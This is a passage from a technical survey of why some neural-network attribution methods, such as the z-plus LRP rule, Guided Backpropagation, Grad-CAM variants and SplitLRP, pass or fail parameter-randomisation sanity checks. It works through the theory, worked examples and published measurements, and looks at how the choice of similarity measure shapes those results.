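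These figures are convincing evidence that the z-plus rule loses information about channels, but they don't establish that the whole map is fixed. In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine separately at each position, so it could be 1 everywhere even if later layers made one part of the map brighter and another dimmer. The input has only three colour channels, which also raises the similarity at the final step. The random-logit test does compare whole maps, and the z-plus rule does just as badly on it.

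A popular compromise uses the z-rule in the dense layers and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, its maps change under randomisation, but the change looks like a local rescaling of the same picture. The dense layers can still affect which regions are emphasised, but not which details appear within them. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the compromise does not prevent convergence across the image.

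The tests also include methods that the theorem does not cover. The LRP rules alpha-2 beta-1 and alpha-5 beta-4 both pass some negative relevance. Alpha-2 beta-1 still converges, while alpha-5 beta-4 converges less on VGG-16 but considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps are noisier. PatternAttribution, which multiplies the weights by an estimate of where each neuron's input carries signal, also converges, although Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must. Non-negative matrices are therefore sufficient to explain why a method forgets the later layers, but methods without them can forget those layers too.

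### Why DeepLIFT remembers

DeepLIFT is complete, a property that Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta. Like the z-plus rule, it can keep positive and negative quantities apart, but it lets one influence the other. For inputs above their reference values, the backward step through a linear layer is

$$r^{+}_{l} = W_{+}^\top r^{+}_{l+1} + W_{-}^\top r^{-}_{l+1}.$$

Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the backward signals for positive and negative differences from the reference, and $W_+$ and $W_-$ hold the positive and negative weights. The second term carries the negative signal into the positive one. Under the Rescale rule, the two signals are equal, so the step reduces to multiplying by the full weight matrix with its signs intact, as in an ordinary gradient. The cone argument doesn't apply to such a matrix, because a sum that includes subtractions can point outside the cone.

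Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the mixing. In their ablation, the positive signal passes only through positive weights and the negative signal only through negative ones. The positive signal then meets a chain of non-negative matrices. The negative signal meets non-positive ones, but the product of any two of those is non-negative, so it should converge as well. The ablated version did converge, about as fast as the z-plus rule. (On ResNet-50, numerical problems drove the similarity to 0 in the first layers, so that part of the result is hard to read.)

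The ablation changes the mixing and also breaks completeness. In the running example, ReLU(2*a* − *b*) at (3, 2), DeepLIFT gives (6, −2). Without the negative weight, *b* gets nothing and the map becomes (6, 0), which sums to 6 instead of 4. So the ablation can't separate the effect of losing the mixing from the effect of losing the correct total. But it is hard to attribute the loss of information about the later layers to completeness, since that loss occurs only in the incomplete version.

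### Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation. The method keeps the negative entries in its weight matrices and applies an additional ReLU to the backward signal, so the backward pass isn't multiplication by a fixed chain of matrices. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gives a different explanation, that the method approximately reconstructs its input.

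They start with a random network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a dense output layer. Take a single patch of the image, $y$. Filter *i* has weights $w_i$, and $V_i$ is the weight that connects its response at this patch to the logit. The patch's contribution to the Guided Backpropagation map is proportional to

$$\sum_i \max(0, V_i)\; w_i\; \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0].$$

The last factor is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 otherwise. The gradient has the same formula with $V_i$ in place of $\max(0, V_i)$.

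For example, suppose the patch is (1, 0) and there are eight filters of length one, pointing in directions 45 degrees apart. Only the three at −45, 0 and 45 degrees respond. If their output weights are −1, −1 and 1, the gradient is about (−1, 1.41), which points away from the patch. Guided Backpropagation drops the two negative weights and returns (0.71, 0.71). Whatever the output weights are, its result is either zero or within 45 degrees of the patch, because it can only add positive multiples of the three filters that respond.

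With many filters, the errors average out. If all the weights are independent normal numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the average term in the sum is

$$\frac{s^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|},$$

which is the patch itself, rescaled. For the gradient, the average is zero because positive and negative output weights cancel, so only noise remains. The choice of class affects the map only through the $V_i$, and averaging removes nearly all trace of it. Putting the patches back together gives the whole image, on the assumption that all patches have about the same length. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error in the average below 0.1.

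This explanation depends on each filter seeing only a small patch of the image, and experiments support it. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters, the Guided Backpropagation map of a tabby cat looked like the cat, while the gradient looked like noise. In a random fully connected network, both looked like noise. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and a smaller image, the fully connected network produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

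Nie and colleagues extend the argument to deep random networks by showing that the backward signal reaching the first layer behaves approximately like the random $V_i$. For trained networks, they argue that the learned filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so the method recovers only part of the image. To explain why the result still doesn't depend on the class, they compare the weights into two neurons of VGG-16's first dense layer and find very similar histograms. This is weak evidence, because two neurons can have the same distribution of weights arranged quite differently.

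Their experiments on the trained VGG-16 are stronger evidence. They altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. They also loaded the trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. Loading trained weights beyond the first layer of the last convolutional block made almost no difference to the Guided Backpropagation map.

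Guided Backpropagation does depend on the early layers, however. Nie and colleagues got a blurry map when only the first convolutional layer was random. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when randomisation reached the early layers. The 2018 pictures from Adebayo and colleagues therefore make these methods look less dependent on the network than they are, but the methods are still insensitive to the later layers.

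### One explanation for both?

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, are dissatisfied with having separate theories for two methods that produce such similar maps. They measure alignment, the cosine similarity between a map and the input, and argue that both methods increase it at every layer.

They define a negative filtering rule as a backward pass that sets some terms to zero and so increases the inner product between the backward signal at a layer and that layer's activations. Guided Backpropagation does this by dropping negative signals, the z-plus rule by dropping negative weights, and RectGrad by dropping small contributions at each ReLU. In their first theorem, they generalise a result of Nie and colleagues by proving that any such rule returns approximately the input in a random network with one hidden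 layer and enough filters. The weights need not be normally distributed, as long as they favour no direction.

For deeper networks, they argue that if the signal at a hidden layer already resembles that layer's activations, the signal one layer down should resemble the input more closely than it would if the hidden layer's signal were random. Their second theorem proves this for one hidden layer whose neurons have mutually orthogonal weight vectors of equal length.

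The two theorems are only loosely compatible. The first requires many filters, but a 27-dimensional space (a 3 × 3 colour patch) can contain at most 27 orthogonal ones. Zheng and colleagues also treat the z-plus rule's normalisation as a single factor that rescaling the map removes, although each neuron has its own denominator. Those denominators make the rule complete, so in their account completeness plays no part in the failure.

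The measurements agree with the theory better than these gaps suggest. Zheng and colleagues started with the ordinary gradient in VGG-16 and switched layers to a negative filtering rule one at a time, from the top down. As they switched more layers, alignment with the input rose in both random and trained networks. It rose less in the trained one, whose weight vectors are less orthogonal and vary more in length.

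They then ran three experiments to challenge the earlier explanations. In the one aimed at Nie and colleagues, they drew random weights from a normal distribution, from a ring (which favours no direction), and uniformly from −1 to 1 for each weight (which favours the corners of a cube). The ring did about as well as the normal distribution, and the uniform weights did worse. These results support the more general theorem but don't really count against the older one, which assumes normal weights but doesn't imply that other distributions must fail.

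To challenge Sixt and colleagues, they deleted weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them. They kept only 0.25 per cent of the inputs in dense layers and only the first row and column in convolutional filters. The maps lost much of their content. If the lower layers had converged to a true rank-1 matrix, changing the layers above them could not have altered the maps, so the result shows that VGG-16 does not converge that far across the whole image. But Sixt and colleagues had already said that convolutions converge mainly within each position. Relevance that enters at only a few positions can then reach only the parts of the image in their receptive fields, so we would expect gaps under Sixt and colleagues' account too.

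The remaining experiment concerns a third explanation. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that neurons with large activations tend to contribute most to the random layers after them. Their theorem considers two groups with the same number of neurons, one with activations at least ten times those of the other. The chance that the weaker group contributes more to the next neuron is about 3 per cent or less. Attribution maps should therefore keep highlighting the same strongly activated regions.

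Zheng and colleagues passed back only the largest 10 per cent of a layer's activations, and then only the smallest 10 per cent of the positive ones. The two maps differed noticeably when the signals started from low layers but hardly at all when they started from high layers, so large activations can't be the main reason these maps persist. Zheng and colleagues count this as a success for alignment, but the rank-1 theorem predicts it equally well for the z-plus rule, since two very different signals enter near the top and come out the same.

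| Change | Rank-1 account | Alignment account | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise the upper layers | Picture stays for the z-plus rule; no prediction for Guided Backpropagation | Picture stays for both | Stays for both |
| Delete most upper weights | Picture stays if convergence is complete, gaps if it is only local | Picture degrades | Degrades |
| Start from small activations near the top | Same picture for the z-plus rule | Same picture | Same picture |
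| Let positive and negative signals mix, as in DeepLIFT | Picture changes with the upper layers | Not tested | Changes |

The two accounts are more compatible than Zheng and colleagues suggest. The rank-1 theorem explains why the z-plus map converges to one direction regardless of the later layers, but not why that direction looks like the photograph. Alignment explains the resemblance, and also applies to Guided Backpropagation. In both accounts, the problem arises when a method discards negative terms during the backward pass, before they can cancel positive ones.

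Zheng and colleagues view the maps themselves more favourably, as showing the input information that the network uses to decide. That seems to claim too much about the later layers. If a map stays the same after those layers are randomised, it can show what information reaches them, but not which part of it they use.

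## Removing the sign at different stages

A method can remove negative quantities at every layer of the backward pass, just before it sums the channels of one layer, or in the finished map, and it loses different amounts of information at each stage. Suppose two channels of a network contribute 5 and −4 to the score at one point of an image. They sum to 1, and setting negative totals to zero afterwards changes nothing. If the method drops the −4 before adding, the result is 5, and if it takes absolute values before adding, the result is 9.

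Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, ran ablations of the backward pass and of the sum over channels. They compared methods that discard negative quantities with versions that keep them, always on VGG-16, and used three tests:

- Class correlation. For each image in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, they computed maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes and correlated the two, using HOG features. A value near 1 means that the map hardly depends on the class. The measure comes from *There and Back Again* (2020).
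- The pointing game, on images that contain several kinds of object. A map scores a hit if its highest value lies on the right object. In a restricted version, the map for the top-scoring class stands in for the maps of all the other classes. If accuracy hardly falls, the maps for different classes probably point to the same place.
- Cascading randomisation, on 1,000 ImageNet images.

The first two tests gave numbers, but Khakzar and colleagues published the randomisation results only as curves and example pictures. These show which methods respond but don't give exact figures.

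### During the backward pass

The table pairs each method that drops negative quantities with a version that keeps them. The last two columns give pointing-game accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Negative quantities | Class correlation | Pointing game | Restricted game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Kept | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Dropped | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| RectGrad, modified | Kept | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
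| RectGrad | Dropped | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| LRP-0 | Kept | 0.59 | 51.1 | 44.2 |
| LRP-γ with γ = ∞ | Dropped | 0.99 | 50.6 | 50.0 |

RectGrad lets a backward signal through a neuron only if the signal times the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so negative signals never get through. The modified version compares the absolute value of the product with the threshold, which lets large negative signals pass. With a threshold of zero, RectGrad is the same as Guided Backpropagation, and the modified version is the same as the gradient. The first four rows therefore separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of dropping negative signals. A threshold alone raises the correlation from 0.44 to 0.72. Dropping negative signals raises it to 0.99 with or without a threshold.

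The last pair uses a rule with an adjustable preference for positive weights:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,u_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,u_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad u_{ij} = w_{ij} + \gamma\,w_{ij}^+,$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of neuron *i*. With γ = 0 the rule uses the weights as they are, and as γ grows it approaches the z-plus rule. For ReLU(2*a* − *b*) at (3, 2), the scores are (6, −2) with γ = 0, (4.8, −0.8) with γ = 1, and (4, 0) in the limit.

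These scores always sum to 4, because the fractions that divide up a neuron's relevance sum to one for any γ. The LRP pair is therefore especially useful for separating completeness from positivity. The rule stays complete and only its treatment of negative contributions changes, yet the correlation between classes rises from 0.59 to 0.99.

The randomisation curves match the table. RectGrad and the positive limit of LRP were about as insensitive to randomisation as Guided Backpropagation, while the versions that keep negative quantities all responded to it.

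This is good causal evidence, at least for VGG-16, because each pair differs in one rule and the effect has the same direction in all three. The cause can't simply be that the finished maps contain no negative scores, because Guided Backpropagation and the gradient can both produce them but respond very differently.

Keeping the sign doesn't guarantee a class-specific map. Khakzar and colleagues note that gradient maps for different classes still look alike on many images, and that earlier papers disagree about this. Part of the 0.44 may be due to the similarity measure, HOG, which mainly records edges. If the gradient for the lowest-scoring class is roughly the negative of the gradient for the highest, the two maps have edges in the same places.

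### In the finished map

Grad-CAM applies a ReLU only after it has added its weighted feature maps together. Lerma and Lucas (2022) explain in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* that the ReLU is meant to keep only features with a positive influence on the class. Grad-CAM maps are therefore always positive in the strict sense, but they change when the weights are random. They also had the lowest class correlation (0.03) in the study by Khakzar and colleagues, and their pointing accuracy fell from 74.1 to 48.9 per cent in the restricted game.

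An example with two channels shows why. Suppose an image shows a dog and a cat in front of a wall, and the last convolutional layer has these values at the three places:

| | Dog | Cat | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, activation | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 2, activation | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Channel 1, gradient of the "dog" logit | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Channel 2, gradient of the "dog" logit | 3 | −9 | 3 |

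The average gradients are 1 and −1, so the weighted sum for "dog" is (5, 0, 1) − (0, 4, 1) = (5, −4, 0). The final ReLU turns this into (5, 0, 0). If the average gradients for "cat" are −1 and 1, its weighted sum is (−5, 4, 0) and its map is (0, 4, 0).

Grad-CAM removes the negative score only after the channels have cancelled each other on the wall and channel 2 has lowered the score for "dog" where the cat is. Randomising the dense layers affects the map in the same way as choosing another class, since both change the gradients and leave the feature maps unchanged. If the random weights reversed the signs of both average gradients, the highlight would move from the dog to the cat.

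The final ReLU cannot be why Grad-CAM passes randomisation tests. If two maps differ after the ReLU, they must have differed before it, so the signed map also changes under randomisation.

The ReLU does affect completeness. Some networks average each feature map and compute the logit as a weighted sum of these averages. The formulas in *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) imply that the signed Grad-CAM scores in such a network sum to the logit, apart from any bias. The signed map is therefore complete, but it can contain negative scores. Applying the ReLU makes the map positive but usually incomplete. The map responds to randomisation both with and without the ReLU.

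### Before the channels are summed

Khakzar and colleagues also made a version of Grad-CAM, called GradCAM_Pos, that takes absolute values before adding the channels. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had already proposed a related method, Grad-CAM++, which keeps only the positive gradients across positions before combining them into a channel's weight. They prefer positive gradients because these indicate features that increase the output.

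Grad-CAM++ also multiplies each gradient by a coefficient from a complicated formula. Lerma and Lucas found that the coefficients are nearly always close to ½, so the method is almost the same as Grad-CAM with positive gradients. (They also found software that uses only positive gradients but still calls the method Grad-CAM, so two programs with that label may produce different maps.)

The example gives these maps, with scores for the dog, the cat and the wall:

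| Version | Map for "dog" | Map for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| Absolute values before summing | (5, 4, 2) | (5, 4, 2) |
| Positive gradients only | (10, 8, 4) | (5, 12, 4) |

With absolute values, each map highlights both animals and even the wall, and the class makes no difference. With only positive gradients, both animals still appear in each map, but the class affects their relative strength. Channel 2 has an average gradient of −1 for "dog", but the average of its positive parts is 2, so a channel that counts against the class gets a positive weight.

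The effect could be stronger in VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 = 196 positions. Suppose the gradients at those positions are independent normal numbers with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Their signed average is close to zero, and its sign varies from channel to channel. The average of the positive parts is about 0.40*s* in every channel, give or take 0.04*s*. All the channels then get nearly the same weight, and the map is roughly the sum of the feature maps, whatever the class or the weights in later layers. Real gradients aren't independent, so real maps should keep some information about the class.

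The measurements fit this picture:

| Method, last convolutional layer | Class correlation | Pointing game | Restricted game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 66.2 | 54.1 |
| GradCAM_Pos | 0.69 | 60.4 | 58.1 |

In the randomisation test, Khakzar and colleagues found that GradCAM_Pos maps did not change noticeably, and that Grad-CAM++ became less sensitive when they applied it to earlier layers.

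Applying GradCAM_Pos to earlier layers raised its class correlation to between 0.94 and 0.99. Ordinary Grad-CAM gives meaningless maps at these layers because, according to *There and Back Again*, averaging the gradient over all positions removes class information. GradCAM_Pos instead gives maps with sharp edges. A user might mistake them for high-resolution explanations, but Khakzar and colleagues argue that they are no longer attribution maps.

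FullGrad, the method of Srinivas and Fleuret, has the same problem. Its complete list of scores keeps the signs, but to make the heat map, FullGrad takes absolute values before summing over channels and layers. The heat map had a class correlation of 0.48 and was considerably insensitive to randomisation, even though the original scores are complete.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend using only positive gradients with a different measurement. They multiply an image by its map, which leaves mainly the highlighted parts visible, and record how much the network's confidence falls. When they allowed negative gradients in Grad-CAM++, the average drop on 2,510 images was 32.4 per cent, compared with 28.5 per cent for Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM also uses negative gradients, so this comparison cannot show that they are harmful. The larger drop may come from the special coefficients in Grad-CAM++.

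Lerma and Lucas made a cleaner comparison between positive gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM on 4,219 images. The network's confidence in the masked images was typically 16 to 25 per cent higher with positive gradients, which may therefore be better for locating objects. This is compatible with the results of Khakzar and colleagues, because a map that highlights every prominent object will usually include the right one.

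It is less clear that dropping the sign before the sum is harmful by itself. Khakzar and colleagues also tested GradMid, which makes the gradients positive and sums them without multiplying by the activations. Its class correlation was 0.29 at the last convolutional layer and at most 0.43 at earlier ones, no higher than the plain gradient's 0.44. Its pointing accuracy fell by 7.6 points in the restricted game, the same drop as the gradient's. They present GradMid as another method that shows salient features irrespective of the output, but these results do little to support this. The harm in GradCAM_Pos seems to come from combining positive weights with activations, which resemble the image. Testing a signed version of GradMid would help separate the two factors.

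Grad-CAM and GradCAM_Pos also differ in more than the stage at which they remove the sign, since Grad-CAM uses a ReLU and GradCAM_Pos uses an absolute value. In the example, taking the absolute value of the finished map would give (5, 4, 0) for both classes, so the function matters as well as the stage. Comparing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes may exaggerate this effect, because their gradients are more likely to point in opposite directions than those of most pairs of classes.

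### A network split into two positive parts

*Hidden Monotonicity* gives numbers for a randomisation test of methods based on non-negative weights. Instead of discarding negative weights, it moves them into a second network. Any ReLU network *f* becomes a difference *g* − *h*, where *g* and *h* have only non-negative weights and are therefore monotone, which means that raising an input never lowers their output. The split relies on the identity

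$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p - q) = \max(p, q) - q.$$

For ReLU(2*a* − *b*) at (3, 2), the positive contribution is *p* = 6 and the size of the negative contribution is *q* = 2. The neuron becomes a pair, with a positive member of value max(6, 2) = 6 and a negative member of value 2. Their difference is the original output, 4. In deeper layers, each member of a pair receives inputs from both members of the pairs below, and negative weights connect members of opposite sign. Splitting the neurons this way doesn't change the network's predictions.

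SplitLRP applies the ordinary ε-rule to this doubled network, starting from the positive output, which is 6 in the example and goes entirely to *a*. The scores in the two streams together sum to the output of *g* instead of *f*, and the tested maps show only one stream, so the maps are not complete for the original network. They aren't strictly positive either, since one version had a localisation score (the share of the total attribution that lies on the object) of −0.036, which requires some negative scores. The test is therefore more about positive weights in the backward pass than about positive maps.

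The experimenters replaced the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 with Gaussian noise and averaged the similarity between the old and new maps over a test set of photographs:

| Method | HOG | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.446 to 0.562 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitCAM, six versions | 0.724 to 0.804 | 0.096 to 0.729 | 0.148 to 0.319 |
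| SplitGrad, six versions | 0.677 to 0.795 | 0.149 to 0.711 | 0.091 to 0.306 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |

The order of the pixels in the SplitLRP maps hardly changed. Deconvolution, an older method that, like Guided Backpropagation, discards negative signals at each ReLU, gave almost the same result.

The lower SSIM values probably come from a change of scale. SSIM compares brightness and contrast as well as structure, so a map with the same pattern but a different total can score well below 1. SplitLRP would look more responsive than integrated gradients if SSIM were the only measure.

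SplitCAM multiplies the gradients in the split network by the activations, and SplitGrad uses the gradients alone. *Hidden Monotonicity* states that both methods change substantially more than all the baselines, but its figures support this only for SSIM. On HOG, both methods change less than most of the baselines.

*Hidden Monotonicity* attributes SplitLRP's insensitivity to gradients that explode when all the weights are non-negative. This explanation is incomplete, because LRP rescales the relevance at every layer and so keeps its total fixed. The rank-1 theorem of Sixt and colleagues explains the insensitivity better, because it concerns the direction of the relevance rather than its size.

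SplitCAM and SplitGrad avoid the problem by bringing subtraction back. Each pair of neurons has two gradients, one for its positive member and one for its negative member, and at every layer the methods subtract a fraction α of their sum from both. Suppose the gradients are 7 and 5:

- With α = 0, they stay at 7 and 5.
- With α = 0.4, they become 2.2 and 0.2.
- With α = 0.5, they become 1 and −1, which is the original network's gradient apart from scale.

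The two gradients always differ by 2. Only their common part shrinks, and it depends on the sizes of the weights but not on the input.

Two of the SplitCAM versions differ only in α. The signed rank correlation after randomisation was 0.389 with α = 0.4 and 0.096 with α = 0.5. This suggests that removing more of the common part makes the map more sensitive to the later layers, although HOG and SSIM hardly differed between the two versions.

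SplitCAM and SplitLRP differ in more than this subtraction, because LRP divides relevance by a different rule. The final absolute value does not explain their different results, because when versions of both took the absolute value of the finished map at the same layer, the rank correlations were 0.342 for SplitCAM and 0.999 for SplitLRP. Running SplitCAM with α = 0 would test more directly whether the missing subtraction is responsible, but the randomisation experiment includes only α = 0.4 and α = 0.5.

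## What a pass or a failure measures

The SplitLRP maps in *Hidden Monotonicity* looked almost unchanged when compared with rank correlation, but not with SSIM. So part of the difference between passing and failing methods may come from how researchers compare maps, and completeness and positivity can directly affect that comparison.

### Dividing out the total

Completeness fixes the sum of a map's scores, but rescaling the map to fit between −1 and 1 removes that information. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, using integrated gradients as their example. Suppose randomisation cut the output of the running example from 4 to 0.4 but left the ratio between the scores unchanged. The map would go from (6, −2) to (0.6, −0.2), but dividing each map by its largest score would give (1, −0.33) both times.

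Keeping a map's total wouldn't make the test more informative, because a fixed drawing scaled to sum to the logit would then pass whenever the logit changed.

Cosine similarity ignores scale, as rank correlation does, but SSIM does not. It takes a patch at the same place in both maps and multiplies two factors. The first compares the average scores in the two patches, and the second is

$$\frac{2k + c}{u + v + c},$$

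where *u* and *v* are the variances of the scores in the two patches, *k* is their covariance, and *c* is a small constant. If one map is the other shrunk to a quarter of its size, and the scores average zero, SSIM is about 0.47 even though the pattern is identical. That is close to the values for the SplitLRP maps.

The choice of divisor matters too. Binder and colleagues divide by the root mean square of the scores, because a single pixel can determine the maximum. If 10,000 scores have a typical size of 1 and one of them is 50, dividing by the maximum shrinks the rest to about 0.02, while dividing by the root mean square, which is about 1.1, leaves them at about 0.9. Dividing by either one discards the original total of the scores.

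### Discarding the sign

The dispute about signs predates the best-known version of the tests. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that random and trained networks give similar maps, both visually and quantitatively. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note on that paper that, for integrated gradients, the similarity came from the analysis, which took absolute values and counted pixels that score zero whatever the network does.

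Black pixels always score zero with a black baseline, and nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, so any two networks agree exactly on most of the map. Suppose a fraction *z* of the pixels score zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated. The zeros then share the lowest ranks, and the expected rank correlation works out as

$$\frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}.$$

This is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. The first figure agrees with a simulation in which Sundararajan and Taly found more than 0.8. The effect disappears with signed scores, because the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking and the signs on either side are unrelated.

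They repeated the cascade on a small MNIST network and averaged over 50 images. With absolute values and all pixels, the correlation stayed high throughout. When they left out the black pixels, it dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomised, then levelled off at about 0.4. With signed scores and all pixels, it fell to 0.0. Multiplying the images by random vectors gave a correlation of 0.424, so the 0.4 that remained without the black pixels comes from the input factor.

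Sundararajan and Taly also drew positive and negative scores on separate channels. Parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as randomisation proceeded, and whole strokes broke into disconnected pieces. They printed the sum of the scores under each picture, and this sum approached zero.

The reply is convincing about what the correlation measured. But the black pixels are also part of the picture a user sees, and they stay blank whatever the weights are, so the digit keeps its outline. They should be left out when measuring dependence on the weights, but not when predicting what a viewer will notice. Sundararajan and Taly agree that predicting what viewers notice needs more work. They tested one method on one dataset, and they don't claim that its maps are trustworthy.

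Some researchers still discard the sign. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares absolute values because sign conventions may differ between the original and randomised maps. This is reasonable for the z-plus rule, whose whole map changes sign if the logit turns negative, but it is a weak reason for integrated gradients, where completeness fixes the sign convention and so a reversed score is a real change.

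### Maps that look alike because they are positive

Positivity can raise a similarity score even when two maps have nothing in common. Take two maps whose scores are independent normal numbers with mean zero. Their expected cosine similarity is zero, because positive and negative products cancel. After taking absolute values, every product is positive. With *a* for a single score, the expected value in a large map becomes approximately

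$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}|a|)^2}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]} = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64.$$

More generally, two independent non-negative maps whose scores have mean *m* and standard deviation *s* have a cosine of about $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$. Smoother maps have a smaller *s* relative to *m*, so their cosine is closer to 1. If *s* is 20 per cent of *m*, the cosine is about 0.96.

Rank correlation doesn't have this problem. When Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures on pairs of Gaussian noise maps, the average rank correlation was 0.0002 with signed values and 0.0004 with absolute values. Taking absolute values therefore raises the rank correlation only if the large scores are in the same places in both maps, as they are when both contain the input as a factor.

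*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) provides a real case of high cosine similarity without a shared pattern. The network is a small vision transformer for medical images. It divides each image into 196 patches and computes each logit as the average of the patches' evidence, so the raw evidence is complete once divided by 196. To draw a map, the method passes the evidence through a softmax, which makes every score positive and makes the scores sum to 1 instead of the logit.

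Angelakis compared maps before and after randomising all the weights, using four images from each of seven datasets. He measured cosine similarity, rank correlation and the share of patches in the top 10 per cent that stayed there. That share would be about 0.10 if the two rankings were independent.

| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map built into the network | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
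| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

(The two rollout methods trace how attention passes information between patches from layer to layer.)

The built-in map hardly changes when measured by cosine similarity, but it keeps about two of its top twenty patches, the overlap expected by chance. Angelakis concludes that cosine alone is unreliable for smooth non-negative maps. The calculation above supports this conclusion, because independent maps whose scores vary by about 20 per cent would have a cosine of 0.963.

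He also calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method on every measure. In his own results it has the lowest cosine similarity, but it is the second least sensitive of the six methods on rank correlation and overlap. With only 28 images, small differences between methods mean little.

Positivity could also have raised the cosine similarities with which Sixt and colleagues showed that the z-plus rule loses information about the later layers, but it can't plausibly explain them alone. The median similarity was above 0.999999, which independent positive scores would reach only if they varied by no more than about 0.1 per cent of their mean.

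### Noise gets the best score

A method can also pass by producing noise. If a method ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers every time, its two maps would be unrelated, and it would pass on any measure that treats a lack of correlation as success. Sarpong and Commey describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a map to count as an explanation, and this method is an extreme example of passing without explaining the network.

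Binder and colleagues state the point as a theorem about SSIM. Fix the average scores in each patch and suppose that the covariance between the two maps is not negative. The expected size of SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and the minimum is at most

$$\frac{c}{u + v + c},$$

where *u* and *v* are again the variances and *c* the small constant. The second factor of SSIM makes the reason clear, since zero covariance leaves only the small constant in its numerator. Allowing negative covariance doesn't rescue the measure, because unrelated noise still scores close to zero.

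This matters for the plain gradient because, in deep ReLU networks, it varies so sharply from one input to the next that it resembles noise. Some of its success in randomisation tests may come from this noisiness rather than from what the network has learned. A low similarity score could have either cause, so Binder and colleagues object to ranking methods by it. *Playing the network backward* cites them as its reason for leaving out SSIM, but keeps HOG. This only partly solves the problem, because unrelated noise also scored about zero on HOG in the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues.

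### What survives at the bottom of the network

Cascading randomisation leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, so Binder and colleagues argue that a good map should stay partly the same. If a pixel doesn't affect the output of the lower layers, it can't affect the output of any network built on top of them, and its score should remain near zero.

They illustrate this with VGG-16. They randomised everything above its twelfth layer five times and drew LRP maps. A lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant, while a hat and the outline of a fish stayed prominent. They then mapped the summed activations of the twelfth layer, without any classifier on top, and found a similar pattern.

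Large activations also tend to remain influential. If the groups are equal in size, a group of weak neurons has about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing a group ten times as active. If there are nine times as many weak neurons as strong ones, the bound on that chance rises to about 9 per cent, so the scale of the activations is preserved less reliably when only a few neurons are strongly active.

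Skip connections preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34 at a time and found that the 1,000 logits before and after were still strongly related. The LRP map also barely changed. When they separated the relevance passing through the skip connection from that passing through the random weights, only the second part had changed. If the output is mostly the same, a map that changed completely would be misleading.

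These arguments show that zero similarity is the wrong target, but they don't justify a map that stays almost identical after randomisation. The lower layers may respond to both a dog and a cat, and only the upper layers determine which animal counts towards the logit. Pixels that the lower layers ignore should keep their scores of zero, but that is no reason for all the other pixels to keep their ranking. The theorem about activations concerns the size of contributions, so it doesn't justify keeping their signs.

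Binder and colleagues also point to a conflict with another kind of test. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph one by one and recorded how much the network's confidence fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, confidence fell more when the patches were chosen using Guided Backpropagation or several LRP variants than when they were chosen using the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. This roughly reverses the order from the randomisation tests.

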